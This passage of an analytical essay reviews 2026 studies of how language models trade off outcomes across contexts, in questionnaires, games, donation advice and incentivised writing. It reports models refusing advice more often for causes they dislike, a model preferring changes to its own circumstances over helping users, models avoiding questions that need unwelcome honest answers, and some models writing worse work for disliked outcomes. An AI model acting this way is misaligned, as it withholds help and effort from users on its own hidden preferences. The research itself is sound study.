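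The changes in rank are better evidence than the changes in exchange rates. Comparing the largest of five rates with the smallest exaggerates the typical difference. Between two contexts, the rate changed by a factor of about 1.55 on average. The rate also depends on where zero is set. Suppose that writing a news article raises the utility of "no change" by 0.5 relative to everything else. The death then scores 1.5 and the money 0.5, so the rate rises from 2 to 3, although the gap between them is still 1 and the model would choose between them just as often as before. The ratio can also become extremely large when a utility is close to zero, as it did with a price coefficient near zero in the hotel experiment. In Mistral Small 4, one pair in twenty had a largest rate at least 155 times its smallest. The controls for paraphrase and temperature covered only the country questions, so there is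 no figure for ordinary rewording to compare with 2.47.

### Why the shifts don't look random

Trhlik and colleagues call the context effects "structured, not stochastic". On the country questions, all five models moved toward the Global South when writing a vlog script and toward the Global North in the neutral condition, each compared with its own average. If each model were equally likely to move either way, all five would move to the same side in a given context only one time in sixteen, yet they did so in at least two of the five contexts. In the utility experiment, rank changes were 39% larger in comparisons that involved the Reddit post than in the others.

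The neutral condition was the second most unusual in that experiment. The models reasoned formally there, as they did for a school essay, but hedged more than in any other context. A bare question is therefore itself a context, and an audit that relies on bare questions measures what a model prefers in that context, not what it prefers independent of context. For the country questions, each model's answers in the neutral condition were near the northern end of its range.

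Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the tasks draw on different parts of what the models absorbed in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from many sources. They note that the effect appears in models from three countries and with different architectures. This fits their explanation but does little to confirm it, because all five models were later trained to act as assistants, and that training could equally well have taught them to adapt to the reader. Testing models without the later training would help separate the two explanations.

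### The writer and the audience

The models may recommend different things in different formats without any change in their preferences, as a ghostwriter might when she writes for a newspaper and then for a video blogger. The vlog script in particular requires the model to speak in the first person as the user who will deliver it, which is close to the persona assignment that Trhlik and colleagues wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects, and add that their conclusion holds whatever the cause.

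That is true for someone who has to rely on the output. A newspaper that asks a model for an article gets the judgments the model makes in news articles, whatever their cause. But the cause matters a great deal for whether an agent has one set of tradeoffs. A ghostwriter has stable tradeoffs of her own and a good model of her clients, and she would go back to her own tradeoffs if she were spending her own money, whereas an agent whose tradeoffs really depend on the task would have no such set to go back to.

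One could look for the difference by asking each model separately which option a typical Reddit reader or a typical teacher would choose. If its choices in a task move toward its own prediction for that audience, that supports the ghostwriter explanation. One could also have the model do something after it finishes writing, such as divide a budget, and see whether the tradeoffs from the essay persist. In an exploratory experiment on free writing, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models each write 2,500 texts on 100 topics, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The ranking of the models on each trait changed with the context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. These scores measure tone, so they provide little evidence about tradeoffs.

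### Who is asking

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, contains a similar result for a change of questioner. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and collected the changes it suggested. It then offered the model a choice between one of those changes and helping a user or avoiding a harm. Minor help, for example, meant saving a user several hours of work.

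When asked a plain question, the model preferred the change in its own circumstances to minor helpfulness 59% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when the prompt began by saying that the question came from the company's model welfare team, and to 91% when the prompt also said that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. (The document is inconsistent about which version produced 83% and which produced 91%, but this order matches the pattern for the other models.) The three figures were 47%, 80% and 90% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 40%, 45% and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

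The same document reports a flip rate, which is how often a model's answer differs from its own majority answer across 30 wordings and orderings of the same question. Mythos Preview's was 8%. So its answers changed little under rewording, but they shifted by 24 points when one sentence told it who was asking. A researcher who had tested only paraphrases would have reported a robust preference. Some comparisons held when the questioner changed. The models ranked in the same order under every framing, and when the welfare team was mentioned, Mythos Preview chose its own circumstances over avoiding a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, only 12% of the time.

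A sentence about the welfare team also hints at which answer the questioner hopes for, so the ghostwriter problem comes up here too. The note about training differs because it gives a reason, and a person who changed her answer after hearing a good reason would not be inconsistent. In a later evaluation, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances, but that comparison also depends on the framing.

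### A principle and its cases

Another way to change the context is to ask about a general principle and then about a concrete case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete scenarios for each. They treated the answer to the general question as a stated preference and the choices in the scenarios as revealed ones, although neither had real consequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to take sides on 84% of the general questions, so they dropped it from the comparison. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 and 0.36, respectively.

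Some of these gaps are real inconsistencies and some are not. In one example, GPT accepted in principle the sacrifice of one life to save five, and it let a self-driving car swerve to hit one person instead of five. But it refused to swerve when the car would hit two people instead of five. Gu and colleagues count this as a switch from one ethical principle to another. However, a model that always requires k lives saved for every life it takes would give both car answers if k is between 2.5 and 5. The deviation arises because the general question offered a choice between principles, when the model may have been applying a weight.

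Another example is harder to explain this way. GPT played Peter, who earns $80,000, and chose an attractive partner with an income of $70,000 over an average-looking one with $90,000. Playing Kate, with the same looks and income, it made the opposite choice, and it explained that choice by compatibility without mentioning gender. The tradeoff between looks and money therefore changed with the character's name. GPT may have been predicting what men and women tend to do, since the prompt told it to be Peter or Kate, and the general question had asked what people in general prioritize, not what the model itself would choose.

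Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 for Gemini, and they take the difference to mean that GPT's internal reasoning shifts more. But this measure uses only the frequencies of the answers, so it can't show what happens in a model's internal reasoning. It also gives more weight to changes that start near certainty. A 40-point fall from 99% to 59% scores 1.22, while a 40-point rise from 50% to 90% scores 0.37.

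### When a model may decline to choose

Claude's neutral answers point to a problem with all these experiments, which usually don't let models answer neutrally. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what happens when neutral answers are allowed. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They also gave the models 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which the options favored different values. The researchers then measured how well the ranking of values from the abstract questions agreed with the ranking from the dilemmas.

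| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for most models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing "equal preference" and "depends" in the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues explain that this removes comparisons in which the model had only a weak preference and a forced answer was mostly noise. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, many models used them so often that too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking. The ranking from the dilemmas in the third row therefore depended on answers the models would not have given if they had been free to decline, so that row doesn't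 show that the models' values contradict their choices.

"It depends" is a reasonable answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, because the question doesn't specify whose privacy or which truth is at stake. The answer is harder to justify when a dilemma includes those details. An agent that still declines to choose may lack a preference, or it may have learned that taking sides attracts criticism. A forced-choice format hides both possibilities because the agent can't decline.

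Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of the values as an instruction before the dilemmas. If the ranking described how the model made decisions, this should have improved agreement, or at least not reduced it. It improved for a few models and fell for many, including all the Claude models.

### Should I pull the lever?

The trolley problem is the best-known test of how someone trades some lives against others. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often sacrificed one person to save the larger number. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in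 March 2026 with four models and four wordings.

The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?". GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time, said no 17% of the time, and refused or evaded the question the other 69%. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. Counting the refusals and evasions as votes against pulling the lever would imply that GPT-4o requires more than five lives saved for each one sacrificed. Leaving them out gives 14% yes against 17% no, which suggests that it is indifferent at about five lives for one. The answers about permissibility imply that it requires clearly fewer than five.

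Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the advisory wording, which makes the question sound like a request for guidance in a real emergency. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also said yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it, with the rest of the question unchanged. He also treats the wordings as equivalent, although an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that distinction in the footbridge case, where it called pushing the man permissible 92% of the time but endorsed it only 0% to 7% of the time under the other wordings. But the model answered yes in the lever case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no, so its answers may not reflect any such distinction.

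GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man, however the question was worded. A rate that depends only on the number of lives can't fit both this and its answers about the lever, since both cases trade one life for five. Fitting both would take a separate penalty for using a person's body to stop the trolley. The refusal to push was also the model's steadiest result. On the lever question, its share of yes answers to an identical prompt fell from 30% on March 5 to 14% on March 14, with no change in the model's version number.

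Earlier tests of this kind had found that even more trivial details affected models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that had asked models which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preferences of the older models they tested. They also found that the original scenarios did not split people's characteristics evenly between the two labels. If the option that spares the young appears as Case 1 in 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favor the young. After they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no clear preference on several characteristics.

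### When the context counts as part of the outcome

Someone who believes that models act on one scalar utility can reply that the context is part of the outcome. On this view, pushing a man to his death and diverting a trolley are different outcomes even if the same number of people die, so a utility function can value them differently. This is a good reply in the trolley cases, because the added penalty for pushing is a single number with an obvious meaning, and it predicts answers to other dilemmas in which someone has to use a person as a means.

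For the writing tasks, anyone making this reply has to specify what the outcome is. If the model is choosing what to put in a school essay, the outcome is an essay, and essays and Reddit posts can reasonably call for different sentences. But then the fitted utilities apply to sentences, and an exchange rate between lives doesn't follow from them. If the outcome is a death averted, the death is the same whether the model is writing for a teacher or for Reddit. If a system with Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings could actually bring these outcomes about, then while writing a school essay it would give up averting a death to prevent an AI from modifying itself, and while writing a news article it would trade back. If it also lost a little on each swap, it could be led around this cycle repeatedly and lose more each time, which is known as a money pump.

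The defender can still insist that a death averted during an essay is a different good from a death averted during a news article. With "no change" fixed at zero, the function then needs 245 utilities for the 50 outcomes in five contexts, instead of the 49 it would need if it ignored context. No choice in the data compares outcomes from different contexts, so the data can't contradict any assumption about how the five sets of utilities are related. As with Shah's construction, the function can fit any change from one context to the next. It still makes predictions within each context, but no longer makes any about how the contexts are related.

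Adding the context to the outcome is informative if a few features of the context predict how the utilities change. Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how formal they are, whether the audience is public or personal, and whether the writer uses the first person. They expect other tasks, such as a LinkedIn post, to fall near or between these. To test this, an analyst could fit the effects of these features to the published choices from four of the tasks and predict the choices in the fifth. If the predictions are no better than those from the neutral condition's utilities, adding the context to the outcome has not helped explain the choices.

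## Offering models the outcomes they say they prefer

In the writing-task experiments, every answer ended in a choice between A and B, with no consequences. An inferred weight is more useful if it predicts behavior less similar to the questions used to infer it. Suppose a travel assistant's answers to a questionnaire imply that it values a sea view at $30 a night. The analyst can first check whether this figure predicts its answers to similar questions that she held back. She can then let it book real rooms and see whether it pays up to $30 a night extra for the view. Next, she could have it plan a whole holiday, in which the room competes with flights and restaurants for one budget. Finally, she can look at behavior that involves no list of options, such as how long the assistant searches for a room with a view or how well it writes a letter asking the hotel for one. A weight can pass the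 early checks and fail the later ones. Researchers ran all four kinds of check on language models in 2026, though not all on the same weights.

### More questions of the same kind

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. The pairs covered four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They fitted the same kind of Thurstonian utilities as Mazeika and colleagues to each model's choices in each domain, for a total of 28 fits. For each fit, they held back 5% of the pairs, or between 459 and 701 choices. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every fit.

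Some of these choices were easy to predict. In the religion domain, every model's three favorite outcomes saved 1,000 people, the maximum, and its three least favorite saved one, so the rule "save more people" would get many of the choices right without considering religion. The policies contain no such numbers, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices between them. The fitted utilities also reproduced the rankings that had alarmed readers of earlier work. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

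### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model says it would rather save 60 giraffes than one jellyfish, its answer has no effect on any animal. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave models' choices a consequence by having them do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote A or B on the first line of its answer and then did that task.

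In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items, such as 80 temperatures to convert instead of 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and some were creative, like inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work of the same length, so no single penalty per word of output fits their choices. This difference increased with capability. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among nine that never do.

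The models also chose between questions from the website Quora, and between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues cut off the professional work after 300 tokens to save money, but they didn't tell the models, which had to choose as if they would finish the job. Nearly every model's favorite questions were a set of 20 that the researchers called "leisure". The researchers made these by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a language model compose a question that each essay could answer. People wrote the other 180 questions, so the models may partly have been favoring the way language models phrase things.

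When choosing between questions, the models also avoided those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This gives odds of about 6 to 1 that a model would choose an otherwise equal question without this drawback.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. On the Quora questions, the share of triples that formed a preference cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Preference strength, the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50%, rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the professional tasks.

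Some models favor an option because of its position, which complicates the relationship between capability and cycles. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for the first option was worth 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1 between equally attractive tasks. Because the order was random, a model that always takes the first option produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. After Wang and colleagues removed the models with strong position preferences, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the professional tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. They consider the unfiltered results more representative because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause, which is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the choices. But if a model ignores the tasks and takes the first one,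 its cycles aren't evidence of conflicting weights, so the professional tasks are weak evidence that capability makes weights more coherent.

On the professional tasks, models that reason had smaller position habits on average (101 points) than models that don't (417 points). Buchanan and Foster found the opposite with investment questions, but they compared the same models with and without reasoning, while this comparison is between different models.

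The models largely agreed on which types of question they preferred, but less on which kinds of work. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for the ten types of question, 0.53 for the nine industries in GDPval and 0.46 for individual tasks, on which some pairs of models hardly agreed at all. All 20 models disliked questions that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgments. Among industries, professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest.

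Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices. A model's choice does determine what the user receives, but the model gives something up only if it cares which work it does, and whether it cares is the open question. Their experiments show that choices with consequences can be orderly. They don't show that a questionnaire would have predicted those choices, because they have no version in which the models choose without doing the work.

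### Advice about donations

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences and then checked whether they appeared in other conversations. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models from two providers, which they did not name. They asked each model which entity it preferred in all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that could receive donations. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the paired choices.

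The researchers then posed as a user who wanted to know which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice followed their own preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among the 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences.

Preferences also predicted refusals. Models often declined to give advice, so Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer to each question, up to 100. Questions about less-preferred entities took more attempts in all five models, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. A user who asks about a cause the model dislikes would therefore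 get more refusals, sometimes with different reasons, without knowing why.

The advice question is close to the original preference question, since both show the model the same two names and require it to pick one. The prompt also said the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have invited the models to use their own taste. Advice matched the pairwise preferences at least as well as the direct ranking did, so models may treat "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. A rank correlation also compares only the order, so it can't show whether an exchange rate carries over to advice.

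### Games, and the mistakes people make in them

In a game, the result of an action depends on another player and on later rounds. Low generosity can then come from not caring about the other player, but also from poor planning. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. Their utility function is

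U = (1/10)·{θ_m·[(1 − θ_a)·X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E}

where X is the model's own money, Y its partner's money and E an environmental score. The weights on money, equality and the environment are θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env, and their absolute values add up to 1. The number θ_a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's money, so at θ_a = 0.5 the model values a token for its partner as much as one for itself. The division by 10 only sets the scale.

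Five more numbers describe how the model gets from this utility to an action:

- β is the precision of the logit formula.
- δ is the weight on later rounds compared with the current one.
- ω is the probability that the model looks only one round ahead.
- b is a tendency to repeat (or avoid) its last action.
- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the model picks an action at random.

In every round, the model chooses a whole number from 0 to 10, so the probability of an action a is

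P(a) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/11

where p_full and p_one are the logit probabilities for a model that plans to the end of the game and for one that looks a single round ahead. Abels and colleagues estimate all of these numbers together by Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values for each.

A simplified public goods game shows why the errors matter. Each player decides how many of their 10 tokens to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives the partner 0.8, and the player puts no weight on equality or the environment. Contributing a token changes the player's utility in proportion to −0.6·(1 − θ_a) + 0.8·θ_a, which is positive when θ_a is above 3/7, so a selfish player, with θ_a = 0, should contribute nothing.

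Suppose the selfish player lapses in one round out of ten and picks a number at random. An analyst who assumes perfect maximization can't explain a contribution of 6 with θ_a = 0. The only value that makes both 0 and 6 optimal is 3/7, at which all contributions tie. She concludes that the player values its partner's tokens at three quarters of its own, and she assigns each contribution from 0 to 10 a probability of 9%. If she allows a lapse rate of 10%, θ_a = 0 fits, and she correctly predicts a contribution of 0 in 91% of rounds.

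Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in this game and two others. In one, players risk losing part of their money if they contribute too little between them. In the other, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the researchers disclosed the partner's strategy so that a wrong guess about the partner would not be mistaken for a preference. They also gave the models 15 standard choice tasks with no strategic element, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else, and fitted the same utility function to those answers.

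The two sets of estimates differed most on how much the models valued their own money. In the standard tasks, all three models had a θ_a of about 0.5, so they valued their partner's money about as much as their own. In every game, θ_a was close to zero. The models also gave the environment a high weight in the standard tasks and a much lower one in the games. They gave equality little weight in either.

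Different weights can lead to the same action, so the researchers also compared predicted outcomes. They looked only at the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. For every model and game, the fit from the standard tasks predicted lower earnings than the model achieved, and poor planning can't explain the gap. It was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the fit predicted a fairly even division and the models kept most of the money.

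The partner often did well in the other two games, but this isn't a sign of generosity. A player who contributes enough to prevent a collective loss also protects its own money, and one who takes less from a crowded resource may earn more from it. Measuring only cooperation would not have distinguished generosity from self-interest.

Estimating weights from behavior also improved predictions when the models had instructions. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 profiles, such as caring only about the environment, and held back a quarter of the scenarios at a time to test predictions. The full model, which fitted both weights and errors, predicted the held-out choices better than an optimal planner that followed the instructed weights. It also beat a version that fitted the errors but kept the instructed weights, so the models were departing from their instructions in consistent ways. Fitting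 only the weights, as the analyst did in the example above, made predictions worse than the full model's on every measure according to the paper's results section, and on most measures according to its discussion.

Weights fitted in one game transferred reasonably well to another. Without refitting, they usually predicted the most likely action at least as accurately as an optimal planner that knew the instructions, with exceptions such as transfers to the resource game for Qwen. A larger problem is that the games resemble one another much more than they resemble the standard tasks, since all three have the same range of actions, the same kinds of outcomes and a partner with a known strategy. Transfer between games also has limits, because instructions to care only about the environment produced an average estimated weight on it of 0.98 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in the resource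 game.

The researchers concede that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from errors, and no amount of behavioral data can fix this, as the example of the submarine with the slow clock showed. A choice may also reflect what the model believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then estimate how bad the model considers each outcome by finding the values that best explain the decision. This works only if the model bases its decision on the probabilities it reports.

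### Work for a good cause

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities they had fitted predict how well a model works. They told each model that it was in a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as a project that saves 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which entry was better.

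They ran three more comparisons to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality. In the first, they added a plea for maximum effort to the end of the prompt. In the second, they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". In the third, they compared harmful outcomes, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows the share of decided pairs won by the high-ranked outcome, the plea, the "world-class" prompt and the harmful outcome.

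| Task | High-ranked outcome | Plea for effort | "World-class" | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstract | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Failure report | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Average | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome did not improve the work. The high-ranked outcome won significantly more often than chance in none of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while the plea for effort did so in 25. The individual tests could have missed a small effect, because the judges declared a tie on more than half of the 8,400 pairs and the researchers corrected for making 28 tests. A typical combination had about 138 decided pairs, and the high-ranked outcome had to win roughly 64% of them for the result to be significant. The average win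 rate is better evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any overall effect is far smaller than that of the plea.

Zhou and Ackerman rule out several explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help either. The models also had room to improve, because entries written for a high-ranked outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons with entries written under the standard prompt, which entries written after a plea for effort had easily beaten.

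### Whether the preferences are idle

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* takes the result as evidence that such questionnaires don't reveal desires that motivate models the way desires motivate people, and suggests that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore "likely not a safety concern". Alternatively, the preferences may be real, but promised rewards may not affect how hard the models try. A conscientious translator may do her best whether her fee goes to a panda reserve or a yacht, so the quality of her translations wouldn't reveal that she loves pandas, though her own donations would.

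To make this more precise, suppose a model chooses its effort e to maximize

p(e)·v − k·e

where p(e) is the probability of winning, v is the value of the sponsored outcome to the model, and k is the cost of a unit of effort. If k is zero, the model does its best for any outcome with a positive v, however small, and the experiment reveals nothing about the size of v. But then a plea for more effort shouldn't improve the work, and it did. If k is positive, effort should rise with v, and it didn't. So if the models treat effort as a cost and believe the sponsor's promise, the fitted utilities are not the v that they act on.

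However, the plea may not have raised effort in this sense. It made essays about 17 words longer on average and failure reports about 66 words longer, with rarer vocabulary, and the judges tended to favor longer entries. The models may have inferred from the plea that the user wanted a more elaborate text, whereas the offer of pandas gave them no reason to think so. The benchmark results fit this explanation. A similar plea did not raise scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and programming, because making an answer more elaborate does not make it more correct.

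The experiment would distinguish these explanations better if one of its comparisons offered a reward that models are known to work for. The plea and the "world-class" label are instructions. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, which does show that models read the part of the prompt about the sponsor. One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and had an effect, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This is only a partial answer, because training against harm could make a model do worse on a bioweapons prompt even if it doubts that the sponsor exists.

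Disliked outcomes may also matter more than the average suggests. In the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of comparisons. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to policies, where models seemed to write worse entries for those they disliked rather than better entries for those they liked. This is one group out of ten, so the result could be chance. If it holds up, a model's preferences would affect its work only when it finds the outcome objectionable enough, which looks more like a partial refusal than a tradeoff weight.

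### Answering questions for a charity

Slama and colleagues had also tested whether models did better work when it benefited entities they preferred. They used BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, and told the models that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the 72 entities. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, but it was statistically significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no relationship. The effects were tiny. For one of the two models that favored preferred entities, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to count an effect in two models as weak evidence of a general pattern.

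Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks, in which models used tools to answer research questions (GAIA) or solve hacking challenges (Cybench). These results are less informative because, as they acknowledge, the experiment could not detect small effects. On Cybench, each model had only 400 runs for its favorite entities and 400 for its least favorite. If a model solved 80% of the challenges, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 5.5 percentage points, much more than the effects on BoolQ. They suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the preferences when a user needs help, or that the preferences are associations learned from text that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on behavior. In the first case, the preferences might return in a model with weaker training to be helpful.

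The outcome on offer may affect how long a model persists at a task even when it doesn't affect the quality of the work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, in an agentic task that led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. The result is based on 50 runs, excluding refusals. It doesn't contradict the essay results, since a model can give up sooner on a cause it dislikes and still write equally well while it works.

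One could test the two explanations for the essays by offering options that differ in effort, as in the experiment with tedious tasks. A model would choose between converting 40 temperatures to save one cockroach and converting 80 to save 60 pandas. If it chose the pandas, the analyst could raise the number of conversions for that option until it switched. The switching point would show how many extra conversions the model would do to save the pandas instead of the cockroach. If it always took the shorter list, whatever the outcome, its preference would not affect its behavior even when it had to choose.
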